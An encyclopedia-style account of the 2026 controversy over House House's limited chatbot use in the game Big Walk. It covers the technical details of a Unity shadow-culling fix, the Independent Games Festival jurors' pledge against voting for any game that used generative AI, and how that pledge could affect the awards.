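# The Dispute over AI-Assisted Code in the Game Big Walk

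## Big Walk, its makers and the events of November 2026

*Big Walk* is a cooperative video game about walking through Australian bushland with friends and solving puzzles. House House, a five-person studio in Melbourne, made the game, and the American company Panic published it on 4 August 2026. In November 2026 the studio disclosed that it had consulted AI chatbots late in development and had adapted some of their answers into the game's code. It estimated that this involved well under 0.1% of the code. Hours before the disclosure, 19 jurors of the Independent Games Festival, a yearly competition for games made outside the big publishers, had pledged not to vote for any game that used generative AI. Together, the two announcements set off an argument among players, critics and developers over whether such a small use matters.

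### The game and the studio

*Big Walk* requires two to twelve players, who share one world. The game has no central server. Panic explains that one player hosts the session and gives the others a private code to join. They talk through the game's own voice chat, which fades as they move apart. Many puzzles take speech away, so players have to wave, write on whiteboards, fire flares or sing to one another. Big Walk's FAQ entry *Wait, why can’t I talk to people in a separate chat?* gives this as the reason for asking players not to use an outside call.

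Critics liked Big Walk a great deal. The review aggregator Metacritic gives the PC and PlayStation 5 versions 91 out of 100 and the Nintendo Switch 2 version, which runs less smoothly, 78. Panic announced that the game had sold a million copies in six days. Marshall (2026) noted in *How Big Walk inspired a new wave of debate on genAI* that by the autumn it was a contender for the Game of the Year prizes that the industry and the press award each winter.

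House House, founded by four friends in 2014, was already known for its second game, *Untitled Goose Game* (2019), in which the player is a goose that torments a village. It sold a million copies in about three months and won Game of the Year at two of the industry's main award ceremonies. The proceeds funded six years of work on *Big Walk*, about twice as long as its developers had first expected. Much of the work was slow and manual. The team stayed in a cabin at Wilsons Promontory, a national park in Victoria, and based the game's map loosely on a laser scan of the park. Kalonica Quigley, the studio's fifth member, made 80 to 100 models of the park's native plants. The sound designer Em Halberstadt recorded kookaburras there and punched the sand on a beach to record its squeak.

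### Chatbots, the festival and the store

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or sound using patterns learned from large amounts of existing work. A large language model, or LLM, is the kind that produces text and code. Companies train it on an enormous body of writing, including code that programmers have put online, until it can plausibly continue almost any passage, one small piece at a time. A chatbot is a conversational program built on an LLM. A programmer can describe a bug to it and get back an explanation, often with a few lines of code.

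Programmers use a model's suggestions in different ways, and the phrase "AI-assisted code" covers all of them. Some read a suggestion and rework it heavily, while others let the model write whole files and barely look at them, a practice known as vibe coding. House House described its own use as relatively modest. It said that it had mainly used chatbots to research problems in third-party code, which is code written by another company, and had sometimes copied snippets as a starting point. Its one detailed example was a slowdown at sunrise and sunset, which it traced to the graphics code of Unity, the ready-made engine it uses to build its games.

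The Independent Games Festival (IGF) matters to small developers because a nomination brings a showcase at the festival and publicity they could hardly buy. Its top award is the Seumas McNally Grand Prize. Developers pay a fee to enter. Judges play and discuss the entries, and a separate panel of jurors for each award chooses the finalists. *A Tiny Bit of AI Has Created a Big Problem* (Hawking, 2026) reports that Austin Walker, a developer and one of the jurors who signed the pledge, put this year's number of jurors at about 50. The 19 signatories are therefore a large minority, but it is not known how they are spread across the panels.

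Valve owns Steam, the largest store for PC games. It asks developers to declare certain uses of generative AI on their games' store pages, and House House understood this request to exclude code and chatbots. Buyers also post public reviews on Steam, so a dispute about a studio can show up in its game's rating within a day.

### From the release to December

House House released *Big Walk* in August without saying anything publicly about AI. It told the Independent Games Festival (IGF) about its LLM use before it told customers, in a short account submitted with the game's entry for the 2027 awards. Sources differ on how voluntary this disclosure was. In its later public statement, which Demonxz95 reprinted in full in *House House Responds to Its AI Controversy Regarding Big Walk*, the studio called the account a "suggested" part of the entry. A festival judge at King's College London recalled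 in Possibility Space's *In Defence Of Giving A Shit* (2026) that the IGF required a declaration of any and all AI use. The difference affects how much credit the studio deserves for candour.

The judges commented on *Big Walk* far more than they usually do on an entry. Each entry has a discussion thread, and according to the same judge, most threads get four or five comments and the most heated get perhaps fifteen. The *Big Walk* thread had 90 when the judge first opened it and ended with around 150. The festival had no written policy on AI that could settle the argument, and it left judges and jurors to vote by their own values. The argument went on for about a month.

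On 9 November, late in the afternoon US Eastern time, Walker posted the jurors' statement on the social network Bluesky. The signatories, including *Her Story* maker Sam Barlow, said they would not vote for any game that used generative AI "in any capacity", including for code. They did not name a specific game. Within the hour, Plunkett (2026) covered the statement for the news site Aftermath in *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote For Any Game'*, which he later described as a fairly standard post.

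A few hours later, people on social media were naming *Big Walk* as one of the main subjects of the jurors' quarrel. At 1:32 a.m. Aftermath published a second report, Plunkett's *Big Walk Used AI In 'The Final Stretch' Of Development* (2026), with the studio's confirmation and full statement. House House also put the statement on the game's FAQ page. The report came just under eight hours after Walker's post. In Melbourne, all of this happened between mid-morning and late afternoon on Tuesday 10 November.

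In its statement, House House sided with its critics, which is unusual for a company being criticised. It wrote that it was not endorsing AI tools, "however minimal" the use, and that it worried voluntary disclosures like its own might help make the technology seem normal or inevitable. It supported the people trying to limit the harm that generative AI does, and apologised that its own use "may not meet their standards". It had made *Big Walk* without an internal AI policy, which it called a failure, and it promised a fuller policy in future.

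Kerr (2026), in *Big Walk developer House House apologises for generative AI usage*, described a broader apology than the studio had made. Demonxz95 wrote that House House considered its use of generative AI a failure of its principles, but the studio had used the word "failure" to describe its lack of a policy.

Reports also disagreed over whether *Big Walk* had caused the pledge. LeBlanc (2026), in *House House Discloses AI Use For 'Under 0.1%' Of Big Walk's Code*, called the game a reason for the jurors' stance. Barlow, in a post that Hawking quoted, said that it "was not the impetus". He said that a large number of entries with far heavier AI use had prompted the discussion, and that *Big Walk* had turned out to be a "tricky edge case". Barlow had taken part and LeBlanc had not, though a signatory also has some motive to deny that the group was targeting one well-loved game. The jurors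 also complained in their own text of a significant increase in entries developed with generative AI, which supports Barlow's account. His account is probably right, though the 150 comments suggest that *Big Walk* was the entry people found hardest to agree about.

Over the following days, players asked for refunds and posted negative reviews on Steam, as GamesRadar+ reported in *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use*. Hawking granted that the studio's use was very different from throwing a game together from AI output, but called "we just asked ChatGPT a question" the small beginning of a much larger problem. The judge who wrote for Possibility Space thought nothing extreme or unfair was going on, and that creative communities are supposed to argue like this about what they stand for. On 15 November, Jay (2026) disagreed in *Actually, it's about ethics in video games engine debugging*, complaining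 that gaming culture had learned nothing from "15 years of online purity mobs".

The festival has announced nothing against the game. Demonxz95 reported that the IGF had disqualified *Big Walk* but gave no source, and *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game* (Popular AI, 2026) found no public ruling of disqualification as of 28 November. As far as outsiders could tell, the game was still in the competition at the start of December, though an unknown number of jurors would not vote for it.

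### Why this studio drew the attention

The amount of AI in the game cannot explain the uproar. The Possibility Space judge, who opposed having such games in the festival, called the studio's use "probably close to the smallest possible amount" that anyone will ever see in a game. The judge wrote that a huge number of other entrants had also declared AI use, including some prominent independent developers who have never mentioned it in public. Most of them have not been publicly identified.

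Part of the answer is what people believed about House House. In Parrish's *A Big Talk About Big Walk’s AI Fallout* (2026), a conversation among staff at the news site Kotaku, Rebekah Valentine, who had championed the game there, said she assumed that many of the games she plays have some AI in them. She had assumed otherwise about this studio because of its past stances and its attention to "hand-crafted detail". The six years, the plant models and the punched sand had become part of what people admired in *Big Walk*, and using a chatbot conflicted with that image even if none of that work involved one.

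House House's past stances were political. Since 2020 it has given at least 1% of its income to Indigenous groups, saying that it makes its games on stolen land. It also kept *Big Walk* off Microsoft's Xbox consoles, in line with a Palestinian-led boycott campaign that lists Xbox as a target. Plunkett directly linked some jurors' disappointment to such positions. But refusing to sell on a console does not commit a studio to refusing chatbots, and Valentine called her own belief an assumption. House House said it had no internal rule on AI for its programmers to break. The studio disappointed an expectation that its admirers had formed from its conduct on other matters.

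Players also learned about the AI use late, three months after launch, through a dispute over prizes and on the same night that 19 respected people in the field declared such tools harmful. A note on the store page in August might have drawn little comment. Ash Parrish, who hosted the Kotaku conversation, thought that many people would have accepted the same disclosure at release, and that having had no chance to choose felt "way worse" than the AI use itself. The game was also, in Parrish's account, very likely in the running for the Grand Prize. If it had been a weaker entry, the jurors could have voted no or abstained, and nobody would have needed to discuss the AI use.

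### What people were arguing about

Much of the dispute was about how much AI use is acceptable. Carolyn Petit, also of Kotaku, wanted developers to be expected to use no AI at any level, because she believed the models rest on stolen labour however little they are used. She did not think *Big Walk* should receive honours at the IGF. Her colleague John Walker also wished that developers would stop using AI. But he believed that nearly all the year's best games had used LLMs somewhere in their code, *Big Walk* about the least of any, and that a "public flogging" would demoralise a great studio and achieve little else. Both objected to the technology, but they disagreed about whether the mildest known case of its use should be condemned as strongly as any other.

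People also disagreed about whether code is different from art. According to Possibility Space, many IGF judges would have accepted a ban on AI-generated pictures or music, but felt strongly that AI-assisted code is now the norm and that the festival could not or should not forbid it. The 19 jurors rejected the distinction. In their view, programming is creative work like any other part of making a game, and neither programmers nor illustrators consented to their work being used as training data.

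The dispute also concerned who must be told about the use of AI. House House answered the festival's question about AI but told Steam nothing, believing that Steam had not asked. Parrish complains that the people paying for the game were the last to find out. A studio can follow every disclosure rule that applies to it and still leave buyers feeling misled if the rules require it to disclose less than they want to know.

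## What the chatbot contributed to the game's code

Almost everything the public knows about the AI in *Big Walk* comes from an answer of a few hundred words that the studio, House House, published on the page Big Walk's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Evelyne (2026), in *Big Walk heeft een beetje AI gebruikt tijdens ontwikkeling*, a news item for the Dutch site N1-UP, concluded from screenshots of the page that the studio added the answer after 23 October. That fits the studio's explanation that it went public because people had started asking. The festival's judges may have read slightly different wording, since they had received an earlier version.

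### The claims in the disclosure

The studio said it used the chatbot in the "final stretch" of development but gave no dates. After six years of work, that could mean the last few weeks or most of the last year. The "difficult technical challenges and bugs" it described do suit a late stage, since programmers often leave speed problems until a game's world is complete enough to measure.

The studio mainly asked chatbots about third-party code, which *Big Walk* depends on heavily. The game runs on Unity's engine and uses Epic Online Services to connect its players. When something goes wrong in software like this, a programmer has to work out how another company's system behaves, often from incomplete manuals and old forum threads, and a chatbot can shorten that search.

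House House did not name the chatbots or say how many snippets it had copied from their replies. It described only one fix in detail.

Finally, the studio claimed that it used generative AI in no other context. Popular AI took this to mean that House House made the artwork, dialogue and music without it, which is the natural reading. The statement covers only the studio's own work, and the studio could hardly vouch for every line that programmers at Unity or Epic wrote.

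House House had an obvious motive to understate its AI use, but it volunteered that it had copied snippets. It probably would have faced less criticism if it had described all of its use as research. It also gave one technical example in enough detail for an outsider to compare it with Unity's documentation.

### Why the game had to draw so many shadows

The example concerns shadows cast by the sun. A game shows movement by drawing a new picture, or frame, many times a second. To draw shadows, an engine typically works in two steps. It first draws the scene as if from the sun, recording only how far the light travels in each direction before it hits something. Programmers call this record a shadow map. The engine then draws the player's view and darkens every point that the sunlight could not reach. A shadow caster is any object, such as a tree or a boulder, that the engine has to include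 in the shadow map because it might block the light.

Every shadow caster takes time to draw, so engines skip, or cull, objects that would make no visible difference. In ordinary drawing, an engine can skip anything behind the player. It can't always do this for shadows, because when the sun is low and behind the player, a gum tree at the player's back can cast its shadow on the ground in front. In *Latest Unity 6 Bug*, a thread on Unity's forum, one developer complained that hidden objects were still casting shadows and ruining the game's performance. Another pointed out that an object can be out of the camera's view while its shadow is still visible.

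Developers usually compromise by limiting how far away shadows are drawn. According to Unity's *Set shadow distance in a scene*, players notice distant shadows less, so an engine can stop drawing them to save work. The saving can be large in a landscape full of trees. Unity's *Optimize shadow rendering in URP* lists the number of visible objects casting shadows among the factors that affect how long shadows take to draw.

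*Big Walk* uses Unity's Universal Render Pipeline (URP). Unity defines a render pipeline as the series of operations that displays the contents of a scene on a screen. Unity offers several ready-made pipelines, and developers can also write their own. Developers can read and alter URP's code, which made the eventual fix possible.

### Two ways to measure distance

House House wanted to skip shadow casters beyond a certain distance from the camera in any direction, but it found that URP measured distance only along the direction the camera was facing.

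Suppose an object lies x metres to the right of the camera, y metres above it and z metres in front of it, with z negative for anything behind. The two distances are:

- forward distance = z
- straight-line distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

Suppose the cutoff is 100 metres and the engine skips every object whose distance is greater than that. A tree 500 metres directly behind the camera has a forward distance of −500, which is less than 100, so the engine draws its shadow. The tree's straight-line distance is √(0² + 0² + (−500)²), or 500, so the engine would skip it if it used that distance instead. These formulas illustrate the geometry and are not Unity's code.

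| Position of the tree | Forward distance | Result | Straight-line distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m ahead | 50 | drawn | 50 | drawn |
| 500 m ahead | 500 | skipped | 500 | skipped |
| 500 m to the right | 0 | drawn | 500 | skipped |
| 500 m behind | −500 | drawn | 500 | skipped |

A player can change the result of the forward test by turning round on the spot. The tree that was 500 metres ahead is now 500 metres behind, and the engine starts including it among the shadow casters. Every object behind the camera passes the test, however far away it is. House House described those objects as "being rendered at an infinite distance", though in practice the edge of the map limited the distance.

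Measuring this way makes sense for shadows. According to Unity's *Camera.layerCullSpherical*, distance culling normally works by moving the camera's "far plane" closer. The far plane is an invisible flat boundary in front of the camera, and the engine draws nothing beyond it. This boundary is enough for visible objects, because the engine has already discarded whatever lies behind the camera, but it isn't enough when an object outside the picture can still cast a shadow into it.

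### Checking the account against Unity's documentation

Unity's documentation largely supports House House. Developers can give different groups of objects their own cutoff distances, so that small things disappear sooner than large ones, and by default Unity measures these distances to a flat plane aligned with the camera, according to Unity's *layerCullDistances*. Shadows from the sun have a similar feature, which also uses a flat plane by default, according to Unity's *Light.layerShadowCullDistances*. Developers can turn on a setting called layerCullSpherical to use a sphere around the camera instead, which is the straight-line test that House House wanted.

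The setting does not help in URP. According to Unity's documentation for version 6.4 of the engine, it works only in the "Built-in renderer", the company's older pipeline. Programmers who work on a pipeline's own code can adjust more culling values, listed in Unity's *ScriptableCullingParameters*, including the shadow distance, the cutoff for each group of objects and the position of individual culling planes. The list does not include a switch from plane to sphere.

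House House therefore does seem to have needed a feature of the old pipeline that had no ready equivalent in the newer one. Moving *Big Walk* to the old pipeline so late in development would have been a strange solution, since much of a game's graphics work is specific to its pipeline, and Unity now describes the old one as deprecated. The documentation matches the studio's account but does not prove it, because House House did not say which version of Unity it used, and Unity does not specify which pipelines the sun-shadow feature covers.

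The documentation also helps explain the odd timing. According to Unity, objects very far from the camera can cast shadows into view, and when the light comes in at a low angle, a great many of them may need to, which adds a lot of drawing time. On flat ground, a shadow's length is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A 10-metre tree casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees, but the shadow is about 114 metres long at 5 degrees and about 570 metres at 1 degree.

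At midday, the tree 500 metres behind the player has no effect on the picture, and the engine can leave it out without measuring any distance. When the sun is almost on the horizon behind the tree, its shadow can reach the player's feet. So can the shadows of many other trees, both nearer and farther away, and the forward test removes none of the ones behind the camera. If this explanation is right, the game should have slowed down most for players walking with their backs to the sun. House House did not mention this pattern, but it reported the slowdown at the two times of day when the sun is near the horizon, which fits the explanation.

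### What "50% slower" means

According to the studio, the game ran 50% slower for around 20 seconds at each sunrise and sunset. The studio did not give frame rates, so this could mean that the frame rate halved or that each frame took 50% longer to draw. In a game that normally runs at 60 frames a second, each frame takes about 16.7 milliseconds. Halving the rate would give 30 frames a second, or 33.3 milliseconds a frame. If each frame took 50% longer, the rate would be 40 frames a second, or 25 milliseconds a frame.

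| Reading | Frames a second | Time per frame | Frames drawn in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 60 | 16.7 ms | 1,200 |
| Half the speed | 30 | 33.3 ms | 600 |
| Each frame takes 50% longer | 40 | 25 ms | 800 |

Many players would notice either drop, especially in a game whose scenery is a large part of the attraction. One player's computer hosts each session, and according to Big Walk's FAQ page, a low frame rate on that computer can disrupt the network and make characters jitter or skip about. The studio did not connect this advice with the sunrise problem, but a badly timed slowdown on the host's computer could plausibly have spoiled a sunset for as many as twelve people.

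### How the studio reached a fix

House House's programmers researched the problem "extensively" and read through URP's code without finding a way to do what they wanted. They then spoke directly to an engineer at Unity, who asked around and concluded that it was not possible. They asked a chatbot only after these attempts had failed. Its first few answers did not help, but a later one contained a possible fix, which the programmers had to modify heavily before it worked. The finished change was about ten lines of code inside URP.

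The engineer's answer and the ten-line fix may both be correct. The documentation lists no URP setting for what House House wanted, so an engineer could reasonably have said that the pipeline did not support it. The studio instead altered its own copy of the pipeline. In that case, the chatbot provided a useful idea about where or how to make the change, after experienced people had stopped looking. The programmers diagnosed the problem, recognised which answers were useless, and did the rewriting.

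House House has not published the patch, so, as Popular AI pointed out, readers cannot see how much of the chatbot's suggestion survived or reproduce the change in speed. "Modified extensively" could mean that the model produced several of the final ten lines almost word for word, or that it produced none of them and the programmers wrote their own code after it pointed to the right part of the pipeline.

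The patch's length also understates how hard it was to write and how much the chatbot helped. A programmer can write the straight-line formula in a line or two. The hard part was finding a place among URP's many steps where such a test would affect only shadows. House House spent nearly all the effort it described on that search, with the chatbot's help.

Some developers thought the studio should have managed without the chatbot's help. During the Kotaku conversation, Parrish mentioned people on social media who had "seemingly solved the exact problem" without AI, but did not name them or show their code. The claim is believable. One participant in the forum thread about hidden objects had already noticed that disabling an object's renderer, the component that draws it, also removes its shadow, and a developer could build a distance check on top of that. It is unclear whether such a check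 would run fast enough across the whole of *Big Walk*'s map. Anyone attempting the problem after 10 November also had a precise public description of the fault and knew that about ten lines would fix it, advantages that House House had lacked. A solution found under those conditions shows that AI was not strictly necessary, but not that the studio gave up too early, since it had already asked Unity.

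In the same conversation, John Walker said he thought LLMs get into games through habit, because programmers now routinely run code through such a tool to check for errors or ask it for a fix. In the shadow example, however, House House turned to the chatbot last. Marshall reported that the studio used an LLM only after meeting a technical issue it could not solve internally. That goes further than House House's account, which describes the sequence for only one problem. The studio may have turned to chatbots much sooner for others.

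### What the 0.1% estimate covers

The chatbot probably contributed to more than ten lines of the game's code. House House described the ten-line shadow fix as "an example" and had already said that it copied snippets in "some cases". The studio gave the total only as a percentage, "well under 0.1%" of the game's code. Several accounts nevertheless treated the ten lines as the total. Marshall wrote that a "mere ten lines" were partially generated by AI, and Demonxz95 reported that the studio had clarified that only about ten lines were involved.

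One-tenth of one per cent is one line in a thousand. The total number of lines this allows depends on the size of the codebase, which House House has not published, so the sizes below are only illustrative.

| Lines in the codebase | 0.1% of the code | The ten-line fix as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 lines | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 50 lines | 0.02% |
| 200,000 | 200 lines | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 lines | 0.001% |

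The smallest size does not fit the studio's figures, because the shadow fix alone would use up the full 0.1%, and the studio estimated "well under" that. At 50,000 lines, 0.1% is equivalent to five fixes of the same length, and at 200,000 lines it is equivalent to twenty, though the true number would have to be lower in either case. These are small amounts by any ordinary standard, but the estimate is compatible with both a handful of short patches and a hundred lines scattered through the game.

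The percentage also depends on what House House counted as *Big Walk*'s code, and the studio did not explain its method. The shadow fix is in URP, which Unity wrote. If the studio included URP and other third-party packages in the total, the codebase would be much larger and the percentage smaller. If it counted only the code its own programmers wrote, it might have left out the shadow fix, or added those ten lines to a total that excluded the rest of URP.

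The estimate is for code that "had anything to do with" the use of LLMs, which should include lines that a programmer rewrote completely after reading a chatbot's answer. This broad definition is generous to critics in one respect, because counting only lines pasted from a reply and left unchanged would give a smaller number. But it is also harder to apply. A programmer can search a project for a pasted snippet if there is a note of where it came from, while identifying every line that somebody wrote differently because of a chatbot's explanation is much harder months later. House House had no AI policy during development, so it may not have kept records for this purpose, and the figure, which the studio called an estimate, could rest largely on memory.

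A larger problem is that a share of code measures only help that resulted in code in the game. House House said it used chatbots mainly for research. Suppose one of its programmers asked a chatbot why a third-party component kept failing, learned that a setting was wrong, and changed it by hand. The chatbot would have saved the team a good deal of work but added almost nothing to that share. If the answer had persuaded the programmer to abandon an approach, it would have added nothing. The shadow example included dead ends like this, where the studio used the chatbot but kept no code.

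House House mainly used the chatbot to ask questions, but its estimate measures code. Even if the estimate is accurate, it reveals little about how often the studio's programmers relied on a chatbot in those final months. A count of conversations or hours would describe the research better, but the studio has published neither. People who object to any use of the technology would not need the number, but those who care about the degree of use have been arguing mostly from the code estimate.

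## The festival jurors' pledge and how it affects awards

Nineteen jurors of the 2027 Independent Games Festival (IGF) signed the statement of 9 November, including Austin Walker, Sam Barlow and Osama Dorias, creative director at Heartloop Games. The festival had already told its jurors they could vote by their own tastes and values, so the 19 could have quietly declined to vote for the games they objected to. They went public because they felt the trend, and the games embracing it, "deserve stronger pushback than a vote in silence".

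### What the signatories believe

The statement, which Plunkett reprinted, begins its argument with a list of harms. The signatories say generative AI harms communities and the planet ecologically, working developers and artists economically, and its own users cognitively and psychologically. They also say it damages an "increasingly fragile information landscape" and weakens workers in creative fields. The list states their beliefs without figures or sources and is not meant to persuade a sceptic.

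They then claim that these harms "do not depend on what is generated", whether music, writing, art, voice-over, marketing material or code. They give code its own paragraph, probably because so many of their fellow judges wanted to exempt it. In it, they defend programming as creative work, including the past code that models learned from without its authors' consent.

The pledge's numbered beliefs concern the kind of thing a model produces. None of them addresses the amount, which is what most people were arguing about with *Big Walk*. The pledge applies to a ten-line patch only because the jurors refused to vote for any game that used generative AI "in any capacity". Whether so small a use can cause the listed harms is a separate question.

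Read literally, those words also cover a studio that asked a chatbot one question and kept nothing from the answer. Garratt (2026), in *It might be impossible to develop a game without some amount of AI exposure*, described another awkward case. Robin Ward co-developed a remaster of *The Roottrees Are Dead*, whose original art came from the image generator Midjourney. Human artists replaced all of it for the Steam release but used the old pictures as a reference. Ward accepts that the remaster would still count as an AI game by a strict "no AI" standard.

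The signatories wrote that developers have not adopted AI tools wholly by choice. They declared solidarity with those whose employers compel them to use AI, those trying to improve policies at work, and people in insecure jobs, who face the most pressure to give up their values. They also included developers who had "experimented with these tools in the past" and now think them a mistake. House House came close to that description within hours, when it apologised and backed efforts to limit the technology's harm. But the pledge makes no exception for studios that regret using AI, so the signatories can still withhold votes from their games.

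In *We feel responsible to push past defeatism*, Kerr (2026) reports that the jurors also called on the festival's organisers to adopt an anti-AI policy. Entries for the 2027 awards had closed eight weeks earlier, so in practice a new policy could apply only to later years.

### Whose position it is

The statement is the position of 19 individual jurors, though many people took it for a ban. The jurors wrote that they did not speak for the IGF or the rest of its jury. The festival's leadership approved the text's release but did not adopt it as policy. The jurors did not name *Big Walk* or any other game in the statement.

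The 19 signatories acknowledged that many jurors had "differing perspectives and significant reservations" about the statement. They wrote that others had worried they could not sign "without professional blowback", and asked readers not to think less of them. Hawking took this to mean that some jurors support the stance but have not said so publicly. If so, more than 19 jurors may withhold their votes, though nobody outside the festival can tell how many more. A juror who was afraid to sign might also vote differently from one who signed.

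Dorias has since defended the pledge as an ordinary use of a juror's discretion. In Garratt's article, he argues that AI use is no different from any other reason a juror might have to personally rule out a game, such as a huge team, problematic leadership or questionable funding. That fairly describes one person's ballot, but it fits the pledge less well because 19 people announced the same reason together, before the finalists had been chosen. The effect on an entrant depends on how many people make the pledge.

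### How the IGF chooses its winners

News reports have called the signatories both judges and jurors. The IGF uses the two words for different groups, and the pledge would matter far less if the signatories belonged to the larger group.

According to the Independent Games Festival's *Game Submission Info & FAQ*, the opening round has 250 to 300 judges, including developers, teachers, critics and journalists. The festival assigns each entry to a random set of judges, depending on which consoles and computers they own, and gives them roughly three to five weeks to play. A judge can recommend a game in any category. Over time the festival assigns each game to more judges, and judges who finish their assigned games can play any others.

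Each award is decided by its own jury of seven to ten specialists, who spend another month or so playing and discussing the games in private. They can see how many recommendations a game received in their category and what percentage of its assigned judges recommended it. The percentage is meant to keep obscure games from losing out to famous ones that attract more judges. The jurors do not have to follow either number, and they often nominate games that few judges recommended.

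Each juror then nominates as many or as few games as they like, a method called approval voting. The games with the most nominations become finalists. The Game Developers Conference (GDC), which hosts the awards, lists the 2026 rules on its *Independent Games Festival (IGF)* page. Each category has six finalists, except the Nuovo Award for unconventional games, which has eight. The panel votes again to pick a winner from the finalists, and the festival counts those votes by hand. Jurors from every panel vote together on the Seumas McNally Grand Prize, choosing among the finalists from all categories.

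The Independent Games Festival received 790 entries for its 2026 awards, up from 484 the year before, so a category with six finalists had room for less than 1% of entries.

Nineteen people would be 6 to 8% of the judges, but about 38% of the jurors if Walker's estimate of 50 or so is right.

### What a few missing votes can do

Suppose a panel of eight jurors chooses six finalists, and six of the jurors would have nominated *Big Walk*. The table shows what happens if two or three of those six jurors have signed the pledge. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the example assumes that none of the other games used AI.

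| Game | Nominations if all vote freely | If two withhold | If three withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Game B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *Big Walk* | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Game C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Game D | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Game E | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Game F | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Result for *Big Walk* | Finalist | Tied for the last place | Not a finalist |

When all the jurors vote freely, *Big Walk* ties with the second most popular game on the panel. If it loses two nominations, it ties with Game F for the sixth place, and if it loses a third, it is out, even though no juror has changed their mind about how good it is. A game that needs five nominations must normally win over five of the eight jurors, but once three have ruled it out, it must win over all five of the others.

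Even fewer abstentions can change the final winner. If each juror votes for one finalist and *Big Walk* leads Game A by four votes to three, Game A wins by three votes to two when two of *Big Walk*'s supporters abstain.

Some factors would reduce the pledge's effect on *Big Walk*. A withheld vote changes nothing if the juror preferred other games anyway. Because jurors can nominate as many games as they like, a nomination that *Big Walk* loses does not automatically go to a rival. Its rivals may also lose votes, since a large number of this year's entrants declared some use of AI to the festival and the signatories have ruled out all of them. *Big Walk* would therefore lose ground mainly to games that declared no AI use.

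A panel could realistically include two or three signatories. The Independent Games Festival lists seven awards for 2027 that would each need a panel of jurors: visual art, audio, design, narrative, character, the Nuovo Award and best student game. If 50 jurors were divided evenly among these panels, each would have about seven jurors, including an average of two to three of the 19 signatories. But how the signatories are distributed is not public. They might all sit on three panels, where they could block almost any game they chose, with none on the other four.

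How the signatories are spread across the juries makes no difference to the final vote for the Grand Prize, because all the jurors take part. Since 19 of the 50 will not vote for a game that used AI, such a game can get at most 31 votes. Suppose 25 jurors would otherwise have voted for *Big Walk* and 20 for its nearest rival. If the signatories liked the game about as much as their colleagues did, *Big Walk* would lose nine or ten of its votes, and the rival would win comfortably. To beat a rival with 20 votes, or 40% of the jury, *Big Walk* would need 21 of the 31 other jurors, about two-thirds. To be eligible, it would also have to reach the final of at least one category, where the spread of signatories does matter.

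The opening round may already have hurt *Big Walk*. The judge who wrote for Possibility Space estimated that a third of the judging pool would refuse to consider a game that used AI. That would be 80 to 100 people, many more than signed anything, though the judge gave no count to support the estimate. If 30 judges had received a game and 18 would otherwise have recommended it, losing a third of those recommendations would cut its score from 60% to 40%. Jurors can disregard a low score, and a game as famous as *Big Walk* hardly needs a high one to get their attention. A low score would do much more harm to a little-known game that declared a similar amount of AI use.

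### Where Big Walk stands

According to Popular AI, the festival had still not announced by 1 December that it had disqualified *Big Walk*. Demonxz95, who reported a disqualification without citing a source, may have read the pledge as a ban or confused the festival with the similarly named Indie Game Awards. Windows Central reported that the Indie Game Awards disqualified *Expedition 33* over AI in 2025.

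The IGF could probably remove the game. Its 2026 rules let judges and jurors refuse any game at their sole discretion, and require them to be confident that the developers made each one in the "indie spirit". Nothing suggests that anyone has used this power against *Big Walk*. Removing it over AI would conflict somewhat with the festival's assurance that each juror could decide the matter alone.

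The IGF will name its finalists in January 2027 and its winners on 3 March. Even then, the pledge's effect may be hard to see. If *Big Walk* is not chosen, the signatories may have kept it out, or the panels may have preferred other games. Only the vote counts, along with the names of the jurors on each panel, could begin to show which happened.

The signatories promised nothing about other awards, which have their own voters. The Game Awards, one of the industry's biggest ceremonies, announced its nominees about a week after the disclosure. *The 2026 Game Awards Nominees Are* (Dean, 2026) lists six nominees for Game of the Year, including *Grand Theft Auto VI* and *Resident Evil Requiem*. *Big Walk* was not nominated for that award, or for direction, narrative, art direction or music. It does appear among the 71 titles in Khipur's *The Game Awards 2026*, a user-compiled list, so it received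 at least one nomination.

*Big Walk*'s absence from the Game of the Year nominees may not have been because of AI. Critics had considered it a contender, but also several far bigger games, and no voter has publicly given AI as a reason for leaving it out. Its nomination in another category shows that The Game Awards did not exclude it altogether. The winners will be announced on 10 December.

### Dorias and the charge of scapegoating

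Dorias agrees with critics of the uproar that House House did not deserve to become a scapegoat, telling the interviewer for Garratt's article that other independent developers had also disclosed AI use to the IGF but not on Steam. He still stands by his promise not to vote for any such game.

The two views are compatible. The pledge treats every entry that declared AI in the same way, and jurors could read all the declarations, but the public learned about only one. House House therefore took nearly all of the anger for something that many entrants had done, some to a much greater extent. Those entrants will lose the same votes in private. The signatories did not arrange this, and they kept the game's name out of their statement. But they might have guessed that it would come out, since they released the statement after a month of argument, much of it about *Big Walk*, in an industry where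 people talk.

The pledge also depends on studios' honesty, because signatories mostly learn about AI use from the studios themselves. House House lost all 19 votes for reporting a use that nobody would have detected, while a developer who used a chatbot every day and left the form blank would keep them. Dorias believes that a "deserved stigma" keeps most small developers from adopting AI widely, but the stigma may also lead some of them to use AI without disclosing it.

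### The missing policy

The strongest criticism of the festival itself came from Mike Cook, an AI researcher who agrees with the signatories about AI. Smith (2026), in *The Lie-In*, identified Cook as the judge behind the Possibility Space post. Cook objected that developers had paid to enter, usually $75, without any warning that a large part of the judging pool would not consider a game that used AI. Cook did not blame the jurors, who had set their own limits on AI because the IGF asked them to.

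Cook therefore wanted the festival to adopt a policy, whether for or against generative AI. Some judges had replied that a ban would be pointless because nobody could enforce it. Cook accepted that people could cheat. PROCJAM, a game-making event that Cook helps to run, forbids generative AI, but an entrant could sneak some in fairly easily. Cook argued that with a written rule, outsiders know what to expect from a competition and insiders can point to the rule when they find a violation. Getting caught would also do much more damage to an entrant's standing in the community. Cook doubted that House House would have taken that risk.

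Ward similarly guessed that the studio would have been less likely to use a chatbot if it had known that doing so would rule out an award. But a rule published with the IGF's call for entries would have come too late to change what House House did, because *Big Walk* came out on 4 August and entries opened on 10 August. It would, however, have saved the studio an entry fee. A festival has to announce its rule a year or more ahead, and then keep it, to influence how people make games.

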